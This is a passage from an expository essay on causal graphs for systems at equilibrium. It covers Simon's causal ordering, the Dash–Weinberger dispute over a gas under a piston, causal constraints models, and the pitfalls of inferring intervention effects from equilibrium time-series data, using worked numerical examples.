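Randomly varying the lengths of springs lets us test an equilibrium graph using correlations. Bongers and Mooij consider a row of five masses. Suppose many people build such a row, using springs with equal stiffnesses but independently varying relaxed lengths. Across the rows, the resting positions of the first and fifth masses are correlated, because every spring affects where each mass rests. If everyone pins the middle mass at the same place, each end mass depends only on the springs on its own side, and the correlation disappears. The graph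 predicts this, since pinning the middle mass removes the arrows into it and leaves no connection between the two sides.

Their other example is an enzyme that binds to a substance, called the substrate, to form a complex. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product and frees the enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate, and the product drains away. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes, so it depends entirely on how much there was at the start. With the rates in the paper, the amounts at equilibrium are as follows:

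| Total enzyme | Free enzyme | Complex | Substrate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The 2013 derivation can't handle this, because the system has a different equilibrium for each starting amount of enzyme. In the newer framework, variation in the starting amounts becomes variation among the solutions. The graph still predicts that if someone holds the complex fixed, changing the substrate will not affect the product. Bongers and Mooij confirmed this in simulations. A chemist would also expect it, since only the complex releases the product.

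### Interventions that keep moving

An experimenter might want to shake a mass instead of holding it still. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the derivation to interventions that force a variable to follow a chosen path through time. Each variable in these models is a whole path, and a structural equation gives the long-run path of an effect as a function of the paths of its direct causes. Two paths count as the same if the difference between them eventually disappears. Holding a variable constant is the special case in which the path is flat.

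Suppose someone moves the left mass smoothly back and forth between 0.5 and 1.5 in the thick oil. If each round trip takes a minute, the right mass has time to follow and ends up moving between about 1.75 and 2.25, almost exactly the positions that the equilibrium equation gives for the two ends of the left mass's path. If each round trip takes a second, the right mass moves only between about 1.96 and 2.04, so the equilibrium equation greatly overstates the effect. The equation for whole paths gives the correct answer at both speeds.

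This extension requires the system to end up following a single path that doesn't depend on where it started, instead of requiring it to come to rest. A mass on a spring that is pushed regularly meets the new requirement, because friction removes the effect of its starting position. The rabbits and wolves in the standard model still don't, even though they cycle regularly, because the size of their cycle depends on how many of each there were at the start.

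### Cycles without a unique solution

In a causal graph without cycles, we can always work out the values one at a time, starting with the variables that have no causes in the graph. For any given values of the noise terms there is exactly one solution, and this remains true after any intervention. Bongers and colleagues show that graphs with cycles have no such guarantee. They give two small examples:

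- X = Y and Y = X, which has infinitely many solutions
- X = Y + 1 and Y = X, which has none

Real systems can behave like either of these. If we detach our two masses from the walls but leave the spring between them, they will rest 1 unit apart, so Q1 = Q2 − 1 and Q2 = Q1 + 1. Any two positions that satisfy one equation also satisfy the other, and where the pair stops depends on where it started. In the original version of their 2013 paper, Mooij and colleagues mention that their definition of stability excludes free ends like these. But if someone holds either mass in place, the other again has exactly one resting position.

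Two neighbours playing music can form a system with no equilibrium. Suppose one always wants her music to be a notch louder than his, and he always wants his to be as loud as hers. If either neighbour's volume is fixed, the other's settles. If neither is fixed, both keep turning up the volume until the equipment can't go any louder. Each structural equation correctly describes how one neighbour responds to the other, but no pair of volumes satisfies both equations.

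A cyclic model may also have a unique solution before an intervention but none or several after it. The usual rules for reading independences off a graph may give wrong answers, and an arrow or chain of arrows may be misleading about the effects of interventions.

Bongers and colleagues therefore define a class of "simple" models, in which any subset of the structural equations has a unique solution for the variables on their left-hand sides, given the other variables. Our original two masses form a simple model because, given the position of either mass, the other has exactly one resting place, and if nobody holds either of them, the only solution is 1 and 2. The model of the neighbours is not simple because its two equations have no joint solution.

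Every model without cycles is simple, and simple models with cycles keep most of the advantages of models without them. Any intervention on a simple model produces another simple model with a unique probability distribution, and the arrows have their ordinary causal meaning. The rule for reading independences off the graph has to change somewhat in general, but the usual rule still works for linear models like the one of the masses. FCI, the algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, also works unmodified on data from simple models, given a suitable version of faithfulness. Its output must be interpreted differently, though, because the graph behind the data may contain cycles.

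## Whether an equilibrium graph must predict every intervention

The equilibrium graph for two masses on springs correctly predicts where either mass will rest if someone holds the other in place. The graph for a gas under a movable piston correctly predicts the effects of heating the gas or loading the piston, but it predicts the wrong pressure if someone pins the piston. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, takes such failures as a reason to be wary of equilibrium graphs. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, replies that a graph can be adequate even if it makes false predictions about interventions that set some of its variables.

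### Simon's order of solution

The piston's graph comes from a method that Herbert Simon published in 1953. Scientific laws are usually symmetric equations, and Simon wanted to explain how causation could still have a direction. As Weinberger explains in *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models*, Simon rejected the answer that causes come first in time. He used the order in which we can solve the equations instead:

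1. Find the smallest self-contained sets of equations, meaning those that we can solve for all their variables without using any other equation.
2. Solve them, and substitute the results into the remaining equations.
3. Repeat until no equations are left.

If an equation contains a variable that we have already solved for, that variable is a cause of whatever we then use the equation to find.

In a gas that obeys PV = kT, P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature in kelvins, and k a constant for a fixed amount of gas. The law alone gives no causal direction, since one equation cannot determine three unknowns. We need two more equations, which depend on the container.

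Suppose a heat bath keeps the gas at 300 K in a sealed, rigid one-litre container. The extra equations are T = 300 and V = 1. Each is self-contained, so we solve them first. P is then the only unknown left in the gas law, so the graph is T → P ← V.

Now suppose the gas is in a cylinder under a piston that can slide up and down, with enough weight on top to balance a pressure of 1 atmosphere. The extra equations are T = 300 and P = 1. This time we solve for V last, and the graph is T → V ← P.

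If k = 1/300, both gases start at 1 atmosphere and 1 litre, but doubling the temperature affects them differently:

| | Pressure | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Either container at 300 K | 1 atmosphere | 1 litre |
| Sealed container at 600 K | 2 atmospheres | 1 litre |
| Movable piston at 600 K | 1 atmosphere | 2 litres |

With a piston, we solve for pressure before volume, but a gas at rest has both at the same time. The direction of the arrow comes from assumptions about which quantities are set independently of the others. The experimenter can choose any temperature for the heat bath, and either the volume of a rigid container or the load on a piston. Simon's method shows which arrows follow from which assumptions, but as Weinberger says, it doesn't produce causal knowledge without causal assumptions.

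The causal graph also depends on which equations we start with. In Dash's example, a 10-newton force accelerates a 5 kg mass at 2 m/s². If the equations are force = 10, mass = 5 and acceleration = force/mass, then force and mass are causes of acceleration. If we replace the last equation with acceleration = 2, the solution is the same but the graph has no arrows. This second set is a bad causal model, because acceleration = 2 would stop being true if someone pushed harder.

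Simon's method doesn't always order every variable. Both equilibrium equations for the masses on springs contain both positions, so we have to solve them together. The method therefore puts the two positions in one group, with no order between them.

### A piston that has not settled

In 1994 Yumi Iwasaki and Simon extended the method to systems that are still changing. Their dynamic causal models can include a variable together with its rate of change. The one that Dash and Weinberger use for the piston works as follows:

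- The pressure is kT/V.
- The gas pushes the piston up with a force proportional to the pressure.
- The load pushes it down.
- The difference between these forces determines the piston's acceleration.
- Acceleration changes the piston's speed, and speed changes the volume.

The piston cannot jump, so at any instant the volume is already given, and we use it to solve for the pressure. Suppose the gas is at rest at 1 atmosphere and 1 litre when its temperature suddenly doubles. The volume is still 1 litre, so the pressure becomes 2 atmospheres, and the upward force is twice the load. The piston accelerates upwards, the gas expands, and its pressure falls. If the piston settles, it does so at 2 litres, where the pressure is 1 atmosphere again.

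The graph contains a loop, in which volume affects pressure, pressure affects acceleration, and acceleration eventually affects volume. Giving each variable a date removes the loop, as it does in the example of headaches and aspirin.

These equations leave out friction, so in Dash's first simulations the piston bobbed up and down forever. It settled once he added a force opposing its motion. His general rule is that a variable can settle only if it affects its own rate of change, or its acceleration if the model includes that too. Without friction, the piston's speed does not affect its acceleration, so the speed never settles at zero.

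We can turn the dynamic model into a model of a gas at rest in two ways. One is to intervene on the volume by holding the piston in place. Its speed and acceleration are then zero, and we delete the arrows into volume, speed and acceleration. The pressure is still kT/V, so the graph for temperature, pressure and volume is T → P ← V, as for the sealed container.

The other is to let the volume settle, which Iwasaki and Simon call equilibration:

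1. Set the speed and acceleration to zero and remove them as variables.
2. Delete the equations by which acceleration changes speed and speed changes volume, along with the starting values.
3. Keep the equation for acceleration, which now makes the upward and downward forces equal.
4. Apply Simon's method to the remaining equations.

The load now determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the volume. This gives the graph for the movable piston, T → V ← P, with an extra arrow from load to pressure. The arrow between pressure and volume points from volume to pressure if someone holds the piston, and from pressure to volume if the piston comes to rest by itself.

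### Pinning the piston

Suppose the gas has settled under the piston at 300 K, and someone pushes a pin through the cylinder wall to hold the piston in place. According to the usual rule for interventions, we should delete the arrows into volume from the piston graph and keep the arrow from load to pressure. The resulting predictions are mostly wrong:

| What someone does | Pressure predicted from the piston graph | Actual pressure |
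|---|---|---|
| Pins the piston at 1 litre | 1 atmosphere | 1 atmosphere |
| Pins it at 1 litre and doubles the temperature | 1 atmosphere | 2 atmospheres |
| Pins it at 1 litre and doubles the load | 2 atmospheres | 1 atmosphere |
| Pushes it down and pins it at half a litre | 1 atmosphere | 2 atmospheres |

Once the pin is in, it can support any extra load, so the load no longer affects the gas. The pressure depends on temperature and volume instead. Pinning the piston therefore creates arrows from T and V to P that the piston graph lacks. This violates the Manipulation Postulate, Dash and Marek Druzdzel's 2001 name for the requirement that an intervention can at most remove arrows into the variable it sets.

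Dash also describes a worse failure. Suppose someone wants the piston to sit lower, and adds the upward force on the piston to the graph. At equilibrium, a greater upward force goes with a higher pressure and a smaller volume, so increasing the force seems sensible. Dash imagines doing this by raising a platform through the cylinder to push directly on the piston. If the push is stronger than the load, the piston accelerates out of the cylinder. This is the opposite of what the person wanted, and nothing in the equilibrium graph indicates that it would happen. Dash asks us to imagine the same mistake with the level of cancer in a group of patients instead of the height of a piston.

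Leaving out some variables can avoid the problem. A graph that omits pressure and has only arrows from load and temperature to volume gives no wrong prediction about pinning the piston, because it has no other arrows. Dash finds this disturbing because people who build causal models are used to adding or removing detail without making the model wrong.

His general condition is that letting a system settle and intervening on it must commute, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. If M is the dynamic model, X is the variable that settles, and U is any set of variables that someone sets, then

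Settle(do(M, U = u), X) = do(Settle(M, X), U = u).

For the piston, X and U are both the volume. The left side gives the sealed-container graph, and the right side gives the piston graph without the arrows into volume.

Dash proves that the condition fails if a variable regulates itself only through other variables in the model, and neither the dynamic graph nor the settled graph has cycles. (The dynamic graph counts as having no cycles if giving the variables dates removes them.) He lists several simple systems of this kind:

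| System | What settles | What it acts through |
|---|---|---|
| Gas under a piston | Height of the piston | Pressure |
| Object moving through a thick fluid | Velocity | Drag |
| Weight on a spring | Position | Spring force |
| Circuit with a resistor and a capacitor | Charge | Current |
| Inverting amplifier | Output voltage | Voltage at the negative input |

Every such system also has variables that someone could set to make it unstable, as the platform does to the piston. Setting them breaks the feedback that lets the system settle.

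The condition holds for a variable that directly affects its own highest-order derivative in the model. The same equation then determines the variable after it settles, so the causal order doesn't have to change. The masses on springs satisfy the condition if the model lists only the masses, because the position of each mass appears in the equation for its own momentum. If we listed the spring forces as separate variables and used Simon's method, the condition could fail. So whether a graph passes Dash's test depends partly on how we describe the system.

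His objection does not refute the derivation by Mooij and colleagues. They would label the balance of forces as the equation for volume, so pinning the piston would replace that equation and leave P = kT/V, which is correct. But with pressure listed as a separate variable, the piston also fails their stability condition, because it would never come to rest if someone could hold the pressure at a value that did not balance the load.

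### Dash's simulations

An equilibrium graph with this defect would be less worrying if no one ever inferred one from data, so Dash simulated the piston and ran the PC algorithm on the results. PC is a simpler relative of FCI that assumes there are no hidden common causes.

Each run began with random values. Dash recorded the variables at the start, let the piston move for up to 1,000 time steps, and recorded them again. He then ran the algorithm on the early and late records separately, using samples of 100 to 10,000 runs. If the algorithm worked well, it should have found the dynamic arrows in the early records and the equilibrium arrows in the late ones.

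The algorithm found the dynamic graph more reliably as the sample grew. Its success rate for the equilibrium graph peaked at around 2,000 runs and then fell, although on average it got fewer than one connection wrong. Dash suspected the rate fell because he had used a statistical test for linear relationships, whereas the gas law is nonlinear. When he replaced the gas with a spring, which made the relationships linear, the algorithm converged on the expected graph in both cases.

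He also simulated a bathtub in which the pressure at the drain settles first, then the outflow and finally the depth. He expected a different graph at each stage, starting with one that had no arrows because all the starting values were independent. With 10,000 runs of each length, the algorithm found all four graphs in the predicted order. When the runs lasted between 20 and 750 steps, it never found any of the graphs exactly, presumably because the bathtub was between stages. Only the last graph, after the depth had settled, failed the commuting condition.

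The piston graph that the algorithm found correctly summarised which variables were independent of which in the late records. But someone who used it to predict the pressure after pinning the piston would get the wrong answer, however much data they had collected.

### Letting go of the piston

Weinberger asks what happens if someone pulls the pin out. Suppose the pin holds the piston at 1 litre, the gas is at 600 K and 2 atmospheres, and the load is enough to balance 1 atmosphere. When the pin comes out, the piston rises until the volume is 2 litres and the pressure is 1 atmosphere. From then on, changing the load changes the pressure. The sealed-container graph predicts none of this, because it has no arrow from load to pressure and applies only while something holds the volume fixed.

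The piston graph fails when the pin is inserted, and the sealed-container graph fails when it is removed. Inserting the pin is an intervention on volume, which the do notation can represent, but there is no corresponding notation for removing it, which Weinberger calls "letting go" of a variable. Under the Manipulation Postulate, therefore, only the piston graph's failure counts as a false prediction. Weinberger considers this arbitrary and concludes that the postulate is no reason to prefer one graph to the other.

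He also rejects the requirement that the two operations commute. Dash justifies this requirement by saying that an intervention shocks a system out of equilibrium, which suggests that the intervention is momentary. But the interventions in Dash's own model are sustained. Holding the piston in place brings the gas to a different equilibrium from the one it would reach if left alone, so there is no reason to expect the same graph.

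The symmetry is less complete than this suggests. The grill's graph covers both a flame that depends on the knob and one that someone sets, but neither the piston graph nor the sealed-container graph covers the other's situation. The piston graph also includes volume as a variable, with no arrow from it to pressure, so it appears to predict the effect of pinning the piston. The sealed-container graph does not include a pin, so its users have less reason to think it covers pulling one out.

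Weinberger accepts that the lack of any warning is a practical limitation. He proposes keeping the dynamic model, which produces both graphs and shows which variables must be left alone or held fixed for each to apply. Dash similarly advises learning dynamic models where possible. They disagree about whether the piston graph is defective or just limited. Because it correctly gives the effects of load and temperature on volume, there is good reason to call it just limited, provided its users know the limits.

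### What counts as setting the pressure

Weinberger's defence requires the piston graph to be right about the causes of volume, including pressure. An intervention on pressure must affect volume only through pressure. Adding weight to the piston, the obvious way to raise the pressure, does not seem to meet this condition. Doubling the load doubles the pressure at rest and halves the volume, but the weight raises the pressure by pushing the piston down and compressing the gas. So while the piston is moving, the weight affects pressure through volume.

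This does not settle how the equilibrium values are related, because they are different variables from the values before equilibrium. But Weinberger admits that he has no example of a physical action that indisputably counts as intervening on the pressure.

Weinberger therefore looks at how temperature affects the relationship between pressure and volume. Under a load of 1 atmosphere, the resting pressure is the same at any temperature, but the volume is 1 litre at 300 K and 2 litres at 600 K. Since temperature changes the relationship without changing the pressure, it must be acting on the volume. Weinberger infers that pressure determines volume in this case. In the sealed container, temperature changes the pressure that goes with a given volume, so volume determines pressure. As in Papineau's account, the independent inputs are the causes.

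A sceptic could accept these facts and still draw arrows from load to both pressure and volume, with no arrow between pressure and volume. Showing that this is wrong would require changing the resting pressure without changing the load, but then the piston would never come to rest. Weinberger does not claim to have proved that changing a relationship is interchangeable with setting a variable, and he allows that the difficulty might give critics a new reason to reject equilibrium graphs. The graph with only load, temperature and volume avoids both this dispute and Dash's objection.

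If pulling out the pin counts instead as an intervention on pressure, the sealed-container graph also violates the Manipulation Postulate. But that graph came from an ordinary intervention on the dynamic model, so anyone who used the postulate to reject it would be rejecting the result of the kind of operation the postulate is supposed to protect.

### Constraints that hold under some interventions

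In *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) propose causal constraints models. Each constraint in such a model is an equation together with a list of the sets of variables that someone can intervene on without invalidating the equation. For example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. A structural equation is the special case of a constraint that holds unless someone sets the variable on its left-hand side.

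We can describe the gas under the piston in the same way:

| Constraint | When it holds |
|---|---|
| PV = kT | Always |
| P = load | Unless someone sets the volume |
| T = 300 | Unless someone sets the temperature |

If someone pins the piston at half a litre, the constraint that pressure equals load no longer applies, and the gas law gives the correct pressure of 2 atmospheres. If someone tries to hold the pressure at 2 atmospheres with a load of 1 atmosphere, the constraints contradict each other and the model has no solution. This is the correct result, because the piston will not come to rest.

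Blom and colleagues use the gas law to show another advantage of causal constraints models. For a gas in a rigid container, a structural causal model of pressure and temperature needs two copies of the law, one solved for each variable. Setting both variables deletes both copies, so the model allows a litre of our gas to be at 600 K and 1 atmosphere, which is impossible. In a causal constraints model the law always holds, so the model has no solution for this combination.

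They also prove that no structural causal model of the four substances in the enzyme reaction can fully describe where it settles. If someone holds three of the amounts fixed, the resting value of the fourth determines its structural equation. Repeating this for each substance gives all four equations, and none of them contains the starting amounts. The equations therefore cannot determine which of their many solutions a reaction reaches.

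Their model adds the constraint that free enzyme plus complex equals the starting total, which holds unless someone sets either of them. With the rates from their simulation, the amount of complex at equilibrium is:

| Total enzyme at the start | Complex, if nobody intervenes | Complex, if someone holds the substrate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Holding the substrate fixed makes the complex depend on the total enzyme, which it did not do before, much as pinning the piston made pressure depend on temperature. But Blom and colleagues also show that if nobody can set the complex, an ordinary structural causal model correctly describes the other three substances. This supports Weinberger's view that whether a model is adequate can depend on which interventions it is meant to cover.

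Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system whose differential equations have a unique solution under every intervention. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses a separate constraint for each set of variables that someone might set, and each constraint just gives the resulting equilibrium. More compact models use the equilibrium equations and any quantities that the system conserves. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that even these models do not yet have the intuitive graphical interpretation of structural causal models. A model that covers every intervention may therefore lack a causal graph.

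### Which equation an intervention replaces

Weinberger reads the 2018 paper as supporting his view that a system can have several adequate descriptions under different constraints. But he notes that Blom, Mooij and a colleague later denied that equilibrium and dynamic graphs like his can be read causally. He objects that this denial conflicts with the rest of the literature.

Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, explains the reason for the doubt. A graph that correctly shows which equilibrium variables are independent may not correctly show the effects of interventions. His example is a simplified version of the bathtub, with three equations at equilibrium:

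- Inflow = outflow
- Outflow = drain area × √pressure
- Pressure = gravity × depth

Simon's method solves them in this order, which gives outflow → pressure → depth. Weinberger finds these arrows hard to interpret as causal. The pressure has to be high enough to drive the required outflow, and the water has to be deep enough to produce that pressure, which sounds more like a purpose than a cause.

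Suppose the inflow is 2 and the drain area and gravity are both 1, in suitable units. The outflow is then 2, and the pressure and depth are both 4. Mooij describes three ways to set the depth, each of which replaces a different equation. If we set it to 1, the results are:

| How someone sets the depth to 1 | Equation replaced | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the tub down so that it overflows at that height | Inflow = outflow | 1 | 1 |
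| Disables the drain and diverts the inflow to the outflow at that height | Outflow = drain area × √pressure | 2 | 1 |
| Seals the tub at that height and keeps it full | Pressure = gravity × depth | 2 | 4 |

So do(depth = 1) is ambiguous. Mooij's notation also specifies which equation the intervention replaces, and his graphs have nodes for equations as well as variables. Simon's order then correctly predicts all three results. Replacing the equation solved first changes outflow, pressure and depth. Replacing the second changes only pressure and depth, and replacing the third changes only depth. Some combinations of variable and replaced equation are impossible. For example, nobody can hold the outflow at 1 when the inflow is 2 if the two must still be equal.

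The same approach works for the piston. We solve the balance of forces for pressure and then the gas law for volume. Pinning the piston replaces the balance of forces with V = 1, so it can affect pressure even though there is no arrow from volume to pressure. Adding weight changes the load in the balance of forces, so we can predict its effects without deciding whether it counts as setting the pressure. Pulling out the pin replaces V = 1 with P = load, so it is the same kind of operation as putting the pin in, as Weinberger thought it should be. After putting the pin in or pulling it out, we have to apply Simon's method again, because the arrows may reverse.

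To use this approach, someone has to know the equations and which one a physical action replaces. A graph learned from records of pressure, volume and temperature contains neither, and Mooij leaves learning his kind of graph from data to future work.

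## Whether equilibrium data show the effects of interventions

Masses on springs come to rest, so a single observation shows where they settle. Noisy systems keep changing at equilibrium, and only their distribution stays the same. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* shows that correlations across many such systems, each observed once, can fail to reveal what would happen if someone held a quantity fixed, even when the system has only two variables, no feedback between them, and nothing hidden.

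### A garden at equilibrium

The two variables change in steps:

- X(t+1) = αX(t) + noise
- Y(t+1) = βX(t) + γY(t) + noise

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1. X affects Y, but Y does not affect X.

For example, let X be the amount of water a gardener gives a flower bed each evening and Y the moisture of the soil each morning, both relative to normal. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.5. Out of habit, the gardener repeats half of any extra watering the next evening. The soil keeps half of its extra moisture from one morning to the next and gains the previous evening's extra water. The noise in the first equation is unpredictable changes in the gardener's watering, and the noise in the second is the weather.

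A researcher visits a large number of these gardens, each on a single day, and records X and Y. Since the distribution is the same every day, we can calculate what the records will show. The variance V of X must satisfy V = α²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − α²) = 1.33. Multiplying the two equations together and averaging gives the covariance C = αβV + αγC, because the noise terms average out. The slope of Y on X is therefore

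C/V = αβ/(1 − αγ) = 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

Now suppose the gardener gives one extra unit of water every evening, whatever happens. The average moisture settles at the value y that satisfies y = β + γy, so

y = β/(1 − γ) = 2.

One unit comes from last night's watering, half a unit from the night before, a quarter from the night before that, and so on.

| | Mean moisture | Variance of moisture |
|---|---|---|
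| Researcher observes extra watering of 1 | 0.67 | 3.70 |
| Gardener keeps extra watering at 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

More gardens would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. The size of the error depends on how persistent the gardener's habits are:

| α | Slope in the data | Response to steady watering |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.40 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 2 |
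| 0.99 | 1.96 | 2 |

If α is 0, the gardener chooses each evening's amount without regard to the previous evening's. Watering and moisture on the same day are then independent, and an algorithm like PC would return a graph in which watering has no effect on the soil. If α is negative, the gardener tends to water heavily the evening after watering lightly, and in the data, watering appears to dry the soil out.

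The mismatch arises because the researcher sees X at one time, while the intervention sets X at all times. This evening's watering has no effect on this morning's moisture. The two are correlated only because earlier watering affected both, the moisture directly and this evening's watering through the gardener's habits. The arrow from X to Y in the equilibrium graph is correct, but the correlation between X and Y in the equilibrium data comes entirely from a common cause, the earlier values of X.

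When α is close to 1, the present value of X is a good estimate of its past value, so the slope is nearly right. In the extreme case of a system without noise, each quantity stays constant once the system has settled, which is why the problem did not arise in the derivation by Mooij and colleagues.

### Adding a hidden common cause

One might try to treat past watering as an ordinary hidden common cause, and *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* suggests in passing that a model of X and Y would need extra variables as confounders. The simplest such model is Y = 2X + R, where R is a noise term that can be correlated with X. The coefficient of 2 gives the right mean response. R must then equal Y − 2X, which has a variance of 4.30 + 5.33 − 3.56 = 6.07 in the equilibrium data.

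Intervening on X does not change R, so the model predicts a moisture variance of 6.07 under steady watering, but the true variance is 1.33. Every linear model with a hidden common cause has this problem, because the mean response determines the coefficient, and the data then determine R.

The model fails because steady watering removes the variation in past watering, which was one reason the moisture varied. The intervention sets the past of X as well as X, whereas an ordinary hidden common cause stays the same when someone intervenes on one of its effects.

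### Replacing watering with its weighted past

The paper's own solution is to use a different variable. If we repeatedly substitute the equation for Y into itself, we get

Y(t) = W(t) + noise, where W(t) = X(t−1) + 0.5X(t−2) + 0.25X(t−3) + …

In general the weights are β, βγ, βγ² and so on. (The paper swaps β and γ halfway through, so its later formulas look different.) The noise here is the accumulated effect of past weather. It has variance 1/(1 − γ²) = 1.33 and is independent of W.

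If we replace X with W, observing and intervening give the same distribution of moisture. Among gardens where W happens to be 2, moisture has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.33. If the gardener keeps the extra watering at 1, W is also 2, and moisture has the same mean and variance. Observing and intervening also give the same distribution for any other schedule. For example, W would be 4 after either four extra units last night and normal watering on all earlier nights, or two extra units every night. This morning's moisture would have the same distribution in both cases, but tomorrow's would differ unless the gardener chose tonight's watering to compensate.

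A researcher who visits each garden once cannot calculate W. With these numbers, the last seven evenings carry 99% of the weight, so a week of watering records would be nearly enough if the researcher also knew or could estimate how quickly the soil dries. The solution shows that a valid structural equation exists, but estimating it takes data about how the system changes over time.

The paper calls it "somehow disturbing" that X and Y need different treatment, since Y refers to one morning while W covers many evenings. One way to treat them alike is to break both series down into waves. If the gardener's watering rises and falls regularly with a period of p days, expected moisture does so with the same period, and its swings are larger by a factor of

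β/√(1 − 2γ cos(360°/p) + γ²).

This factor is 0.67 if the gardener waters more one day and less the next, 1.61 if the cycle takes 12 days, and close to 2 if it takes a year. Intervening on one frequency of X affects only the same frequency of Y. This is only approximate for finite records, but the error shrinks as they get longer.

### Equilibrium models from autoregressions

A constant is the slowest possible wave, which suggests comparing long averages. If the researcher records both variables in each garden for several days and compares the averages across gardens, the slope approaches the true response:

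| Days in each average | Slope of average moisture on average watering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 2 |

This works because moisture does not affect watering and nothing hidden affects both. It does not require knowing how quickly the soil dries.

Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time*, use long-run sums to build equilibrium models for a large class of systems. They start from a vector autoregression, a model popular with economists in which each variable depends linearly on recent values of itself and the others, plus noise. To get the equilibrium model, they add up each variable's coefficients over all the delays and drop the dates. For the garden, this gives

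- X = 0.5X + noise
- Y = X + 0.5Y + noise

Solving the second equation for Y gives Y = 2X + 2 × noise, which has the correct coefficient.

They prove that this model gives the right distributions, with and without interventions, for a variable they call Z:

Z(t) = mean + (sum of the first t deviations from the mean)/√t.

Dividing by t would give an ordinary average, whose random variation disappears in the long run. Dividing by √t preserves it. (The mean has to be the one that applies after the intervention. The theorem itself uses a version of Z without the mean, which would grow without limit if an intervention changed the mean.)

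Z has the same mean as the original variable but a different spread. If the gardener keeps the extra watering at 1, the results are:

| | Mean moisture | Variance | Chance that the soil is drier than normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual moisture on a given morning | 2 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Moisture according to the equilibrium model | 2 | 4 | 16% |

The equilibrium model therefore gives the correct mean but would overstate the risk to the gardener's flowers. This is compatible with the negative result, which concerns the distribution of X and Y on a single day. Cinquini and colleagues say they introduce Z because of that result, and they describe Z as a mathematical tool rather than the process that interests them.

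Like the weights in W, the coefficients come from time series, and they are causal only if the autoregression is causal. For the two towns whose electricity use depended on a hidden cold front, an autoregression fits the records perfectly, and this method would turn it into the equilibrium equation Y = 0.8X, although neither town affects the other. The method allows the noise terms of different variables to be correlated within a step, but Cinquini and colleagues acknowledge that it requires knowing the causal graph beforehand.

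### Interventions that destabilise a system

Cinquini and colleagues consider two kinds of sustained intervention. An additive intervention adds a constant to a variable's equation at every step. If the gardener adds one unit of water each evening on top of the usual habits, those habits amplify the change, so watering eventually rises by 2 and moisture by 4. A forcing intervention pulls a variable towards a target, as the feedback term of Mooij and colleagues does.

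Their theorem requires the system to be stable. An additive intervention cannot make a stable autoregression unstable, but a forcing intervention can, as their next example shows:

- A(t+1) = −0.71B(t) + noise
- B(t+1) = 0.71A(t) + 1.41B(t) + noise

Without intervention, both variables stay near zero. A counteracts B, which would otherwise grow by 41% at every step. If someone holds A fixed, B grows without limit. Cinquini and colleagues compare this to balancing a pendulum upright on a moving cart. If someone stops the cart, the pendulum falls.

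The equilibrium equation for B does not show this. Solving B = 0.71A + 1.41B gives B = −1.71A, which predicts that holding A at 1 will bring B to an average of −1.71. A pull on A makes the system unstable only if its strength exceeds about 0.21. The system stays stable however strongly B is held. A stable system also stays stable under every forcing intervention if its only loops are variables that affect their own later values, as in the garden.

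The paper's experiments test forecasts over time more than equilibrium. In a simulated loan system with seven variables, an applicant's expertise eventually affects their credit score. Cinquini and colleagues fitted an autoregression to 100 time steps and predicted how a change in expertise would affect the score ten steps later. The average error was 0.8% for an additive intervention and 5.8% for a forcing one. With 500 time steps, the error for the additive intervention fell to 0.35%. The error one step ahead was zero, but only because expertise takes several steps to affect the score.

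These results are good, but they cover only ten steps. Expertise keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next in this simulation, so after ten steps an additive intervention has produced only 40% of its eventual change in expertise. The paper also applies the method to population data from 50 countries, for example to predict how an increase in births would lower the average age, but there was no actual intervention to compare this prediction with.

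### Continuous time

Beretta's doctoral thesis, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), extends this work to systems that change continuously under constant random disturbance. For linear systems, he writes down the autoregression that records taken at regular intervals would follow, then converts it into an equilibrium model as before. He says that the interval can be any length and that the resulting models are equivalent.

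They are not equivalent for interventions that hold a variable fixed. Take a continuous version of the garden, in which the rate of change of X is −X plus noise and the rate of change of Y is X − Y plus noise. If someone holds X at 1, Y settles at an average of 1. The equilibrium models predict something else:

| Interval between records | Predicted average of Y if someone holds X at 1 |
|---|---|
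| 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 |

The autoregression describes what happens if someone sets X to 1 at each recording and lets it drift back towards zero in between. These repeated momentary interventions match a sustained one only if the interval between recordings is very short.

The thesis also covers nonlinear systems without feedback between variables. Beretta finds the distribution of the first cause, then holds that cause at each possible value and finds where the next variable settles, and so on down the graph. This is a sensible way to predict the effects of holding variables fixed. But he equates the distribution of Y when someone holds X at a value with the distribution of Y given that X has that value in the equilibrium data. The negative result rules out this step. In the continuous garden, for example, the slope in the data is 0.5, but the response to an intervention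 is 1. An earlier chapter of the thesis describes the negative result, so the mistake looks like an oversight.

In nonlinear systems the mistake can affect means as well as variances. Suppose water flows into a tank at a rate of 1 and drains at a rate of X times the amount in the tank, where X is 1 half the time and 3 the other half. The amount would settle at 1 if X stayed at 1 and at 0.33 if X stayed at 3, which average to 0.67. But if X switches much faster than the amount can adjust, the amount stays close to 0.5, as if X were always 2. Beretta has not yet tested the continuous-time methods on data.

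### Chain graphs as equilibrium models

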